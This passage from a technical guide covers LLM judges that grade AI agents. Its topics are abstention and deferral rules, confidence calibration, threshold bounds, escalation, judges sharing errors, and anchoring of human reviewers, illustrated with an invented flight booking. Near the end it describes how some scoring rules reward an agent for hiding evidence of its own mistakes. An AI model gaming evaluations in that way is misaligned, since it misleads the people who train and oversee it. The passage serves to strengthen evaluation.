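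When the researchers replaced this collection with a full copy of Wikipedia, the judge gave definite verdicts on 48 of the 65. Some of these verdicts may be right, since Wikipedia could contain evidence that the annotators missed. But the result is a warning for C5, where the judge has 20 relevant fares and has to notice that others are missing.

### When judges defer too much

A judge can also defer when the evidence is sufficient. With the annotated evidence included, Qwen 3.5 27B answered "not enough information" on 151 of the 300 claims, although only 45 had that label. The 9B model did so on 93. If each unnecessary abstention counts as an error, the 27B model was right on 156 claims and the 9B model on 186.

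One claim said that a court had sentenced two named men to eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the sentences but didn't name the men. The 9B model accepted the claim, as the annotators had. The 27B model declined to decide because nothing linked the names to the attack. The prompt asked for evidence of the whole claim, so the larger model arguably followed it more closely. Pavlíček and colleagues had developed the prompt with the 9B model and switched off reasoning for both models, so the result doesn't show that larger models generally defer more.

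Whether 151 abstentions are too many depends on what happens to them. The 27B model gave 28 wrong verdicts among the claims it decided, and the 9B model gave 50. The larger model thus made 22 fewer errors but abstained 58 more times, or about 2.6 extra abstentions for each error avoided. The more cautious judge may be the better choice if people review the abstentions and a wrong verdict is several times worse than an extra review. If nobody reviews them, the extra abstentions only leave more claims undecided.

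Models differ widely in how often they defer. In the companion study, ten judges received identical evidence for 215 claims that were labelled either supported or refuted. The number of claims that ended as "not enough information" ranged from 17 for Qwen 3.5 9B to 82 for a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model. The researchers didn't check whether the evidence for each claim was complete, so some of these abstentions may have been reasonable.

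There is less evidence about CANNOT_ASSESS, the option to abstain. Rao and Callison-Burch varied the order of answer options, the number of examples and the number of judges, but none of their tests removed only CANNOT_ASSESS, so their results don't show whether it improves grading or how often a judge uses it needlessly.

### Abstentions that came from the software

An abstention in the final results isn't always the judge's own. In the companion study, a program checked each verdict after the judge had answered and replaced it with "not enough information" if it broke one of four rules:

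- A definite verdict needs at least one passage that the judge has marked, with enough confidence, as pointing the same way.
- For a "supported" verdict, the judge must report that the evidence covers the whole claim.
- If passages point in opposite directions, the verdict must be "conflicting", and a "conflicting" verdict needs such passages.
- If the claim reports what somebody said, a second model call must confirm the speaker, the statement and its time.

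The main test used Qwen 3.5 9B and small collections of annotated evidence. The system returned "not enough information" on 34 claims labelled supported or refuted. In 33 of these cases, the judge had received all the annotated evidence. The judge abstained in 15 of the 33, and in the other 18 it gave another verdict, which the rules overrode.

The rule about reported statements caused the most trouble. A program searched the claims for words such as "said" and "declared" and sent 15 of them to the second model call. That call blocked ten verdicts, seven of which had been correct. The program mistook "states" for a verb in one of the 15, a claim that 35% of revenue "goes to states" in Nigeria. Together, the four rules reduced correct verdicts on the 100 AVeriTeC claims from 71 to 65.

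In other cases the rules caught a real fault but led to the wrong correction. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge concluded in its reasoning that the evidence refuted the claim, but entered "supported" as its verdict. The program found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information". In five of the 18 overrides, the judge's original verdict contradicted its reasoning in this way, and the reasoning was right in all five. A system could ask the judge to resolve such a contradiction before deferring the case.

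Across the ten judges, the rules caused only 85 of the 476 abstentions on claims with a definite label. The other 391 came from the judges themselves. This comparison didn't include the rule about reported statements. The rules' effect also varied by judge. For one model, they removed 15 more correct verdicts than they added, mostly because the model often reported low coverage for claims it had correctly marked as supported.

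A developer should save the judge's original verdict, the final verdict, and the name of any rule that changed it. Otherwise, if there are too many deferrals, the developer may rewrite the judge's prompt when the fault is in the software.

### Clearer labels and examples

Xu compared three versions of the instructions for the same four labels. The shortest briefly explained each label. The middle version defined "conflicting" more fully and told the judge not to label mixed evidence "refuted". The longest also listed four situations where the "conflicting" label applies and gave three worked examples. The table shows how often each judge returned a one-sided verdict on conflicting evidence.

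| Judge | Short explanations | Fuller definition | Definition, situations and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 63% | 29% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 64% | 34% | 30% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63% | 62% | 48% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 59% | 47% | 21% |

The fuller definition accounted for most of the improvement in the first two models. The list of situations and the examples helped the two open-weight models, but the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered. A definition is therefore a sensible minimum, and examples are worth testing on the judge that will do the grading.

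The longest version also led to more false conflicts, although Xu describes it as producing fewer. In the reported figures, judges gave false "conflicting" labels less often when they had only the short explanations. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the longest version prevented 51 one-sided verdicts on the 150 conflicting claims and added 9 false conflicts on the 100 claims with one-sided evidence.

That trade-off looks good partly because more than half of the claims in Xu's sample had conflicting evidence. In AVeriTeC's development set, about 8% of claims have conflicting evidence and 85% have one-sided evidence. At the same error rates, the longest version would prevent about 26 one-sided verdicts per 1,000 claims but wrongly label about 77 one-sided claims as conflicting. It could still be worthwhile if reviewing a claim takes little effort, but a developer should test the wording on a realistic mix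 of cases.

### Listing the evidence first

Xu also had the judges list the evidence for and against each claim in one call, then decide in a second call that included the list. The share of one-sided verdicts on conflicting evidence fell from 29% to 18% for GPT-5.6 Terra, from 30% to 22% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 48% to 39% for gpt-oss-120b, but Mistral Small 4 didn't improve.

Only gpt-oss-120b clearly improved at telling the cases apart, missing fewer conflicts without reporting more false ones. GPT-5.6 Terra's false conflicts rose from 9% to 20%. These results give some support for asking for evidence on both sides in the booking format, but Xu tested two separate calls, and the format uses one.

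The judges sometimes listed opposing evidence and then ignored it, as in 18 of the 27 one-sided verdicts that GPT-5.6 Terra still gave on conflicting claims. Having a program defer every case with entries on both sides would wrongly defer C6 in the booking, where the reply is right about the refund but wrong about the price, and the correct verdict is a fail.

Xu tested a more careful version, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 split each claim into parts and marked any part with mixed evidence. It flagged 13 of the 28 conflicts the panel had missed, but also 21 of the 100 claims with one-sided evidence.

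### Asking whether the evidence is sufficient

Another remedy is to ask whether the evidence is sufficient before the judge decides. In the companion study, a model answered this question after the first search and could request up to two more searches. With the small collections, accuracy stayed the same on two sets of claims and fell by 5.4 points on the third, while the number of model calls roughly doubled. But the judge's input was unchanged for 273 of the 293 claims, so most of the changed verdicts reflect random variation between runs.

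With the full collections, the extra question corrected five verdicts and made five correct ones wrong. Neither result justifies adding the question. However, its answer only controlled the search, and the judge still decided every case, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if an answer of "insufficient" sent the case to a person.

### Checking citations with code

Code can check that a quotation exists, but not that it is relevant. Pavlíček and colleagues tested a procedure, which they call a Tribunal, that checks both. Two model roles propose quotations for or against a claim, and code confirms that each one appears in the cited passage. Another model then judges what the quotation shows without being told what it is supposed to prove. Code derives the verdict from the accepted quotations, or abstains if there are none.

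With Qwen 3.5 9B in every role, the Tribunal decided 166 of the 300 claims and got 78% of them right. The same model as a single judge decided 203 claims and got 75% right. The Tribunal abstained on 132 claims, including 63 that the single judge got right. Using the Tribunal's verdict where it had one and the single judge's verdict elsewhere raised the number of correct verdicts from 186 to 195. Taking the majority of five verdicts from the single judge gave 196 with a similar amount of compute.

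The Tribunal also decided 38 claims when it had only passages written for other claims. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. To refute it, the Tribunal cited a passage about an unrelated story that mentioned a prank website called React 365. The quotation passed the code check because it was genuine. The single judge had correctly declined to decide the claim. In the booking, code could confirm that the search results contain a fare of €231, but a judge or another check would still have to establish that the fare was for 13 May.

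## Setting the deferral threshold from measured confidence

A system can also defer a case on which the judge has returned a pass or a fail. Software gives each verdict a confidence score c and compares it with a threshold λ:

- c ≥ λ: accept the verdict
- c < λ: send the case to a person

Chow's rule sets the deferral threshold from the costs of errors and reviews, but it works only if the judge's confidence score is an accurate probability that its verdict is correct. These scores are often inaccurate, so a developer has to measure how often the judge is wrong at each level of confidence.

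### Four confidence scores and where they fail

A useful score ranks correct verdicts above wrong ones. Researchers measure this with the **AUROC**, the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for one no better than chance. A score is well calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that verdicts scored 0.9 are right 90% of the time. The **calibration error** is the average gap between score and accuracy. Ranking matters more than calibration for setting a threshold, because labelled cases can be used to correct a score that is too high everywhere, but not one that ranks wrong verdicts highest.

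**Stated confidence** is a number that the prompt asks the judge to write next to its verdict. This works with any model, but the number can be badly wrong. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested models in October 2026 on passages from US court opinions. Each model had to choose which of five holdings (statements of what an earlier court decided) a passage cited, or answer that none fit. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case. In a pilot with 1,000 items, GPT-6 Luna picked a holding in 60% of the items that had no correct one, and its stated confidence in those wrong picks averaged 0.91.

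The stated confidence still carried some information, since abstaining when it was below 0.90 cut wrong picks about as much as letting a second model veto the answers. Stronger models can do better. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) had LLM judges state a probability for each possible answer. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 Astra's stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.91, and only 25% of its errors came with a stated probability of 0.9 or more, compared with 68% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors.

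**Label probability** comes from the model's internal calculation rather than the text it writes. A language model computes a probability for every possible next word, so software can read the probabilities of "pass" and "fail" at the point where the model gives its verdict. Not every provider reveals these numbers. Decision models such as the classifier Jev directly return a probability for each permitted answer.

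These probabilities become less reliable when something misleads the judge. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Jev's AUROC was 0.84 on pairs of answers in the same style but 0.76 when the worse answer was the more elaborate one. On 200 general answers without a source document, its AUROC was 0.50, although Jev gave its verdicts an average probability of 0.91.

When a judge compares two answers, their order also affects its probabilities. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) therefore averages the probabilities over both orders before measuring the judge's uncertainty.

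**Agreement across runs** is the share of repeated runs, or of a panel's votes, that support the same verdict. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) used a panel's votes to predict which of two versions would win an A/B test, an experiment that shows different versions to different users. Kappa was 0.14 across all predictions and 0.29 on the 49% of cases where the vote margin was at least 0.6. Requiring a unanimous vote reduced coverage to 25% and did not improve kappa further (0.27). The uncertainty ranges are wide, and 0.6 was one of four thresholds examined, so its higher kappa may be partly due to luck.

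Repeating a request can't reveal an error that the judge makes every time. Li and colleagues sent Jev 96 repeated requests and it never changed a verdict, so a score based on agreement between repeats would have assigned full confidence to all its verdicts, right or wrong. Reversing the order of the answers was more informative, as it changed Jev's verdict on 11.1% of JudgeBench pairs.

**Simulated annotators** are a method that Jung and colleagues devised. The prompt contains a few past decisions by one human annotator, and the judge then gives its label probabilities for the new case. The software repeats this with examples from other annotators and averages the results. With N annotators and possible verdicts y, the confidence is the largest average:

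c = max over y of [p₁(y) + p₂(y) + … + p_N(y)] / N

The table compares the scores on pairs of chatbot answers, using five annotators with five examples each.

| Confidence score | GPT-4-turbo: calibration error | GPT-4-turbo: AUROC | Mistral 7B: calibration error | Mistral 7B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.215 | 0.550 | 0.414 | 0.490 |
| Label probability | 0.217 | 0.642 | 0.374 | 0.457 |
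| Simulated annotators | 0.095 | 0.723 | 0.075 | 0.632 |
| Same method with random labels | 0.113 | 0.705 | not tested | not tested |

In the last row, GPT-4-turbo's scores improved nearly as much with randomly labelled examples as with real decisions. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from averaging over varied prompts, and less from imitating people. The method needs one call per simulated annotator and a stock of labelled examples.

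A developer who runs an open-weight judge can also train a small classifier on the model's internal activations. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 judges on pairs built so that the worse answer looks better. The judges agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time, while classifiers trained on their activations reached 84.6%. The activations gave no advantage on two tasks in which a judge scored single answers against a rubric, so the method looks less promising for cases like the invented booking.

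None of these scores reliably detects missing or conflicting evidence. Xu's panel gave a one-sided verdict on face masks with very high confidence, and Demir cites research in which Jev's confidence stayed high even without relevant information. A threshold should therefore supplement the judge's needs-review option, not replace it.

### From labelled cases to a threshold

To set the threshold, a developer takes a random sample of cases, has people label them, and runs the judge on each one. For every candidate threshold, the developer counts the verdicts that the system would accept and the errors among them. The error rate in the sample could be low by luck, so the developer calculates an upper bound on the true rate. The developer picks the loosest threshold whose bound is within the target error rate, because it leaves the fewest cases for people to review.

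Jung and colleagues use an exact bound from the binomial distribution. With n accepted verdicts and w errors, the bound is the largest error rate R that satisfies

P(w or fewer errors in n verdicts, if the true rate is R) ≥ δ

Here δ is the accepted risk that the bound is too low, so 95% confidence means δ = 0.05.

At a true error rate of 5%, the chance that n verdicts are all correct is 0.95ⁿ, which is 5.1% for 58 verdicts and 4.9% for 59. A developer therefore needs 59 accepted verdicts without an error to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. With one error the requirement rises to 93 verdicts, and with two it rises to 124. Showing that the error rate is below 1% with the same confidence requires 299 verdicts without an error.

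These numbers count only accepted verdicts. If the threshold sends half of the cases to people, getting 59 accepted verdicts requires about 118 labelled cases. The bound also combines false passes and false fails. A developer who worries mainly about false passes can repeat the calculation for accepted passes alone, which requires 59 that people confirm.

As an invented example, suppose people label 200 of the judge's verdicts on C6, the truthful final reply, and the target is an error rate of 5%:

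| Threshold (invented) | Accepted verdicts | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 62 | 0 | 0% | 4.7% |
| 0.90 | 95 | 1 | 1.1% | 4.9% |
| 0.80 | 130 | 4 | 3.1% | 6.9% |

The developer should choose a threshold of 0.90, which gives 47.5% coverage. A threshold of 0.80 would raise coverage to 65%, but the sample is consistent with a true error rate of almost 7% at that threshold, even though the observed rate of 3.1% looks acceptable.

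### What the bound guarantees

Jung and colleagues compared this rule with two simpler ones. The first uses the target as the threshold, so a target of 90% agreement means accepting every score of at least 0.9. The second picks the lowest threshold whose observed error rate meets the target. They tested both simpler rules with GPT-4-turbo as the judge, and used the exact bound to set the thresholds for a chain of three judges. Each calibration used 500 labelled pairs and allowed a 10% risk of missing the target.

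| Threshold rule | Summaries: runs that met 90% agreement | Summaries: coverage | Chatbot answers: runs that met 85% agreement | Chatbot answers: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target used as threshold | 42.0% | 89.6% | 0.1% | 95.2% |
| Observed error rate | 47.5% | 57.7% | 54.4% | 60.9% |
| Exact bound, three judges | 90.8% | 55.7% | 91.0% | 63.2% |

The observed error rate met the target in only about half of the runs, as expected for a rule that leaves no margin for chance variation. The chain with the exact bound was far more reliable at similar coverage. It was also cheaper, because GPT-4-turbo decided only 17.5% of the chatbot pairs that the chain accepted.

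The deferred cases were also harder for people. On average, 81.5% of annotators chose the majority answer on the deferred chatbot pairs, compared with 90.2% on the accepted ones.

The guarantee covers agreement with the human majority, so it doesn't help if the majority is wrong. It also assumes the labelled and later cases are independent samples from the same source. A developer who labels only the easiest bookings will get a bound that is too low.

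### Looking for evidence before deferring

A guarantee alone doesn't make a judge useful, because a judge that defers everything also meets the target. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a system meant to recover some of the coverage lost to deferral. The judge first assesses an answer to a factual question from memory. If its label probabilities are too uncertain, the system searches the web and the judge assesses the answer again with the top three results. If the judge is still too uncertain, the system defers. Each stage has its own threshold.

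The table gives the coverage for Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight judge, on four sets of questions. The target was an error rate of at most 20%, and each run used about 1,000 labelled answers for calibration. The figures in the last column include a correction explained below.

| Question set | From memory only | With web search | With web search, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 93% |
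| Natural Questions | 7% | 82% | 5% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 30% |

The average error rate stayed within the 20% target for all four judges tested, the largest of which was Qwen3 14B. But that target is lenient. With a 5% target, Qwen3 8B decided only 12% of the TriviaQA answers, even with web search, and almost none in the other sets.

Some of the higher coverage that Badshah and colleagues attribute to evidence from the web came from the second prompt. When they ran that prompt without search results, coverage on HotpotQA was 57%. Adding the results raised it to 74%. The search made the judge less certain about 14% to 29% of the answers, depending on the question set.

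A better confidence score also raised coverage. On HotpotQA with a 10% target, the system decided 4% of the answers when its confidence score came from label probabilities, and 44% when it came from a version of the judge trained to predict its own errors. The reference labels in these experiments came from another small model that compared each answer with a known correct one, so the guarantee is about agreement with that model.

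### Searching many thresholds

The bound holds for a threshold that the developer fixed in advance. If the developer tries many thresholds on the same labelled cases and keeps the one with the best result, that threshold may look safe by luck.

The simplest remedy is the **Bonferroni correction**, which divides δ by the number of thresholds. With ten candidates, δ falls from 0.05 to 0.005, and the number of accepted verdicts required without an error rises from 59 to 104.

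Badshah and colleagues chose two thresholds from up to about 1,000 values each, so they searched up to about a million pairs. Their main results don't include the correction. Adding it reduced coverage on Natural Questions from 82% to 5% but made no difference on PopQA. They consider the correction far too strict, since neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same cases, and the uncorrected error rates stayed within the target on average. Still, only the corrected version has a proven guarantee for the thresholds the search picks.

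Jung and colleagues avoid the problem for a single threshold by fixing the order of the tests. They start with the strictest threshold and move to looser ones, stopping as soon as the bound exceeds the target. Because they test a looser threshold only if all the stricter ones have passed, δ can stay at 0.05. The invented C6 example follows this order. A pair of thresholds has no natural order, since one can become stricter while the other becomes looser.

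### When the cases change

A threshold can stop working if the later cases differ from the labelled ones. Badshah and colleagues advise recalibrating after any change to the task, the system under evaluation or the judge model. In the invented booking example, such a change could be a new version of the agent or the judge.

Some changes between calibration and use do little harm. When Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from one group of chatbots and tested on answers from another, their method still met its target in more than 90% of runs. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches about three months later. More than half of the pages in the top three results had changed, but the old thresholds still kept the error rate within the target.

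Neither test changed the kind of question, which can matter much more. Li and colleagues chose a threshold for Jev on 96 labelled pairs, 64 from RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, and 32 from the harder JudgeBench. Jev's verdict stood if its average label probability over both orders was at least 0.7, and otherwise GPT-5.6 Sol decided. This combination was 0.8 points more accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol alone on new RewardBench pairs, but 4.8 points less accurate on new JudgeBench pairs. Most of the calibration pairs came from the easier RewardBench, so the threshold was too low for JudgeBench.

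The same could happen if a developer set one threshold for all six booking criteria, because the judge may be almost always right about C2, the refundable fare, but much less reliable on C6. If there are enough labels, each criterion that the judge decides should have its own threshold.

### Escalating to a stronger judge

A low-confidence case can be escalated, meaning sent to a stronger model before it goes to a person. In the main experiment by Li and colleagues, Jev judged each pair first, and GPT-6 Astra decided those Jev was unsure about. For the first two rows of the table, the researchers had fixed the threshold at 0.9. The other two rows come from a live test on new sets of pairs, with a separate threshold for each set.

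| Pairs | Jev alone | Jev, then GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra alone | Escalated | Cost compared with GPT-6 Astra alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| PPE, new (400) | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 68% | 69% |
| JudgeBench, new answers (170) | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89% | 91% |

Overall, the system escalated 31% of the familiar pairs and 74% of the new ones. The difference comes mostly from what the pairs test and how strict the thresholds were, rather than from novelty. The familiar pairs came mostly from RewardBench, where Jev is as good as GPT-6 Astra, while both new sets test correctness in subjects such as mathematics and code, where Jev is weak. Even among the familiar pairs, the system escalated 65% of those from JudgeBench. The new sets also had stricter thresholds, of 0.95 and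 0.99. At 0.9, the system would have escalated 60% of the new pairs and lost half a point of accuracy.

Li and colleagues chose those stricter thresholds with 100 labelled pairs from each new set. For each labelled pair, they calculated d, which is 1 if only the two-judge system was right, −1 if only GPT-6 Astra was right, and 0 otherwise. They then took the loosest threshold that met this condition:

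mean of d − 1.645 × (standard deviation of d) / √n ≥ −0.02

The left side is a pessimistic estimate of the change in accuracy, and the rule allows that estimate to show a loss of at most two points. On the PPE pairs, a threshold of 0.9 lost exactly two points in the sample, but the pessimistic estimate was a loss of 4.3 points. The rule therefore gave a threshold of 0.95, where the sample showed no loss.

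In simulations on the familiar pairs, a rule that used only the mean of d lost more than two points in 40% to 50% of draws, regardless of the number of labels. With about 100 labels, the pessimistic rule lost that much in about 5% of draws, or 0.6% when RewardBench and JudgeBench had separate thresholds.

A hundred labels are enough for this purpose because the rule only compares the system with GPT-6 Astra, but they couldn't show that the error rate of Jev's accepted verdicts is below 5%. On the PPE pairs, the system accepted about a third of Jev's verdicts, so 100 labels would include about 32 accepted verdicts. Even if all 32 were correct, the upper bound on the error rate would be 8.9%.

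### When judges make the same errors

Escalation helps only if the second judge is right where the first is wrong. Treating agreement between two judges as a sign of confidence relies on the same assumption, which Rao and Callison-Burch tested. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of human-graded texts with ordered scales, and checked how GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had judged the same 84 items. In 96.0% of those verdicts, the LLM judge made the same error as Jev. If their errors had been independent, the share would have been about 50.3%.

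Perplexity's Decider, the other decision model in the study, showed a similar pattern (86.5% compared with 47.9%). More expensive models from the same three vendors still repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors. A system that accepted a verdict whenever a second judge agreed would have missed nearly all of these errors.

Some of these errors may not really be errors. On the sets with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items the raters disagreed about. Unwritten rating conventions may also explain some of them. Either way, the developer can't tell from the judges' agreement that people would give a different verdict.

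Judges share fewer errors when one of them can work out an answer that the other can't. On JudgeBench, Li and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra was right on 60 of the 75 items that Jev got wrong. Yet across three benchmarks, Jev was most confident on 2,332 items, giving them a label probability of 1, and the judges were both right or both wrong on all but two of them.

Demir's legal test gives the best case for requiring agreement. Gemini 3.8 Flash alone cited a wrong holding on 18.4% of the items. When the system accepted its answer only if the Decider gave the same one, the rate fell to 9.4%, and the share of correct answers barely changed. The share of items sent to a person even though the correct holding was available rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. This may be worthwhile if a wrong citation can reach a court, but the Decider still agreed with about half of Gemini's wrong citations.

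Disagreement between judges is therefore a good reason to defer, but their agreement isn't enough to accept a verdict. A developer can test agreement like any other confidence score: people label a sample of the cases on which the judges agree, and the developer calculates the upper bound on the error rate from the errors they find. In the invented booking, two judges that both lack the database entry would probably agree that the agent bought no extras, and only a labeler who had seen the €18 seat charge would catch the error.

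## Reviewing deferred cases and counting them in the results

Somebody still has to give a verdict on a deferred case. Until then, the developer needs a way to report results that shows the case is still undecided.

### What the reviewer receives

The judge's output already names the open criterion, the evidence on each side and the missing fact. For C5 in the invented booking, the reviewer would receive:

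- the criterion and its borderline rule, by which any of several equally cheap fares passes
- the cited evidence, which is the booked fare of €231 and the 20 saved fares
- the missing item, which is the other 14 fares, with a link to the search tool's log
- access to the full record and the database entry

The reviewer needs the full record because the judge chose the cited evidence and may have overlooked something. In one web-agent run that Rosset and colleagues had people label, the agent was looking for the cheapest certified pre-owned Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set the right filters, but a cheaper listing was visible in the results. A reviewer who saw only the filters would probably have passed the run.

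It seems better not to show the reviewer the verdicts on the other criteria, because a reviewer who knows that the agent misstated the price may be more inclined to fail it on C5 too.

The reviewer should be able to answer "pass", "fail", "cannot be settled" or "the criterion is unclear", so that they don't have to guess either if they can't find the missing fares.

### Ordering the queue

When there are more cases than reviewers can handle, the developer can rank them by how much loss a minute of review prevents:

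priority = (expected loss without review − expected loss after review) / review time

Without a review, the developer would have to use whichever verdict has the lower expected loss. The table below uses the earlier losses of 10 for a false pass and 4 for a false fail, and assumes reviewers make no mistakes when they have the evidence.

| Deferred work (invented) | Probability of a pass | Loss prevented | Minutes | Loss prevented per minute |
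|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2: write one rule on vouchers, for 60 cases | 0.50 each | 120 | 20 | 6.0 |
| C6: compare an unclear reply with the database | 0.90 | 1.0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| C5: look up the missing fares in the log | 0.59 | 2.4 | 10 | 0.24 |
| C5: no log exists | 0.59 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Sorting by the judge's uncertainty alone would put both C5 cases ahead of the C6 case, although nobody can settle one of them.

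If reviewers don't finish a ranked queue, the cases they review differ from those they leave, so the pass rate among the reviewed cases is a poor estimate for the rest. Setting aside part of the review time for randomly chosen deferred cases would give a less biased estimate.

### Whether to show the judge's opinion first

Seeing the judge's verdict and reasons can help reviewers notice what they missed, but it can also lead them to accept the judge's mistakes. Rosset and colleagues measured how much annotators changed their minds on 106 web-agent runs. Usually two annotators judged each run, first using the task, the agent's record and the rubric without scores. They then saw the Universal Verifier's verdict and rubric scores and said whether they agreed.

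| Outcome judgements | Before seeing the judge's output | After |
|---|---|---|
| κ between the judge and people | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Runs on which the judge and people disagreed | 21% | 9% |
| Agreement between the two annotators | 79.6% | 82.5% |
| κ between the two annotators | 0.57 | 0.53 |

The annotators changed 34 outcome judgements (16.6%), 33 of them to match the judge's verdict. Of those 33, 31 changed from success to failure and two changed to success. The remaining change was away from the judge's verdict.

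Some of these changes look like genuine corrections. One annotator first accepted an agent's list of services at UPS pickup points because they sounded like normal UPS services. After reading the judge's reasons and rechecking the screenshots, the annotator found that no screenshot showed those services. The same annotator had initially given too much credit to another run, in which the agent found a list of neighbourhood maps but never gave it to the user.

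But the numbers can't separate correction from deference. Annotators who already agreed with the judge had little reason to change their minds, so nearly all changes would go in the judge's direction under either explanation. The annotators didn't simply copy the judge, because they still disagreed with each other on 17.5% of the runs after both had seen the same output. (Their kappa fell even though they agreed slightly more often, because successes became rarer and chance agreement rose from about 0.53 to 0.63.)

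In a better test, someone who hadn't seen the judge's output would recheck the changed judgements. Researchers could also show annotators some deliberately wrong verdicts and count how many they accept.

The paper also reports a kappa of 0.58 on the same runs. It also uses the annotators' labels from after they saw the judge's output, but it averages three separate runs of the judge, with a standard deviation of 0.04. The 0.63 probably comes from the one set of verdicts that the annotators saw. The gap may be random variation, or the annotators may have changed their labels to agree with those particular verdicts.

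This matters for one of the paper's main claims. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another, because its kappa with the annotators was 0.58 and the kappas between annotators were 0.53 to 0.57. But on the labels the annotators gave before seeing the judge's output, the judge's kappa with them was 0.39 and their kappa with one another was 0.57, so the judge was clearly worse than a second person.

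### Experiments on anchoring

**Anchoring** is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested it with 410 crowdworkers, who assigned themes such as "vaccine hesitancy" to quotes from community discussions. Some saw no suggestions, and others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B. Five people labelled each quote in each condition, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

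The workers who saw suggestions adopted them often enough to change the distribution of labels significantly. When the researchers graded the models against those labels, the models' measured performance also rose significantly. Developers risk the same inflation when they test a judge on labels from people who have seen its verdicts.

The suggestions didn't save time. On the main set of quotes, workers averaged 54 seconds per annotation without suggestions and between 66 and 91 with them. Part of the difference may be because workers with suggestions also had to rate them. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the anchoring, since workers failed basic comprehension checks about as often with suggestions as without. Those with suggestions also reported more confidence in their answers, so a reviewer's confidence is weak evidence of independent judgment.

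These tasks were subjective, and people working without a model's help often disagreed about them. Anchoring may be weaker when a reviewer can look up the answer, such as a seat charge in a database.

High agreement is therefore hard to interpret when people have already seen the model's labels. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a model's emotion labels for 40 pieces of text and agreed with the model 70% to 80% of the time. The researchers then tried having the annotators label text without seeing the model's answers, but returned to the first procedure for another 160 pieces. The agreement could mean that the labels were good, that the annotators anchored on them, or both.

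As a compromise, annotators in *WhoSaidIt* (2026) labelled texts in several languages before they saw the model's answers. An expert then reviewed cases of disagreement. The model had caught some examples that people had missed, such as the Italian remark "Questo non sembra vegetariano!" ("This doesn't look vegetarian!"), which suggests that the speaker is vegetarian.

The same order suits deferred cases. The reviewer reads the criterion and the evidence, records a verdict, and only then sees the judge's assessment. If software deferred the case because the judge's confidence was too low, it should hide the judge's verdict until the reviewer has recorded one. The developer can measure the judge against the reviewer's first verdict and use the final one to settle the case. Even the first verdict isn't fully independent, because the reviewer has seen the evidence that the judge selected. Similarly,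 the annotators in the Universal Verifier study used the judge's rubric from the start.

### Scoring a criterion that is still open

Some criteria will still be undecided when the developer needs a score. With the weights used earlier (3 for C1, 2 each for C2 to C5 and 1 for C6), the invented booking earns 7 of the 12 points by passing C1 to C3, and loses 3 by failing C4 and C6. The remaining 2 points depend on C5.

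Rao and Callison-Burch give Autorubric four strategies for a criterion that the judge can't assess. They change what goes into the usual weighted score:

| Strategy | Treatment of C5 | Score | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKIP (default) | Left out of both sums | 7/10 = 0.70 | Missing evidence on criteria that the agent failed |
| ZERO | Value of 0 | 7/12 = 0.58 | Complete evidence, except on negative criteria |
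| PARTIAL | Part of the credit, here half | 8/12 = 0.67 | Missing evidence where the agent would probably fail |
| FAIL | Counted as failed | 7/12 = 0.58 | Complete evidence |

The actual score is 7/12 = 0.58 if the booking fails C5 and 9/12 = 0.75 if it passes. Each strategy replaces these two possible scores with one number. Skipping C5 amounts to assuming that the agent would earn the same share of the points on C5 as it did on the other criteria.

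That assumption rewards an agent for hiding evidence of its mistakes. Suppose the database entry gave the total of €249 but didn't list the seat. The judge could still pass C3 and fail C6, but it couldn't decide C4, because the extra €18 might be a compulsory fee. With C4 and C5 both skipped, the score would rise from 0.70 to 7/8 = 0.88. Training an agent on such scores would favour booking through websites with less detailed receipts.

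Partial credit reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it. An agent still gains when evidence is missing for a criterion it has less than a 50% chance of passing.

ZERO and FAIL give the same score on an ordinary criterion. They presumably differ on criteria with negative weights, where a value of 0 means no penalty. If C4 were worded as a fault with a weight of −2, and C5 counted as 0, the booking would score 5/10 = 0.50 with the seat listed. Without the listing, ZERO would raise the score to 0.70, while counting the fault as present would keep it at 0.50.

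The stricter strategies can be unfair to the agent. If the logging software lost the 14 fares, giving C5 a zero penalises the agent for an error it didn't make. Unless the agent was responsible for the missing evidence, the criterion should stay open, with the score shown as 0.58–0.75. When training requires a single number, it may be best to leave such runs out.

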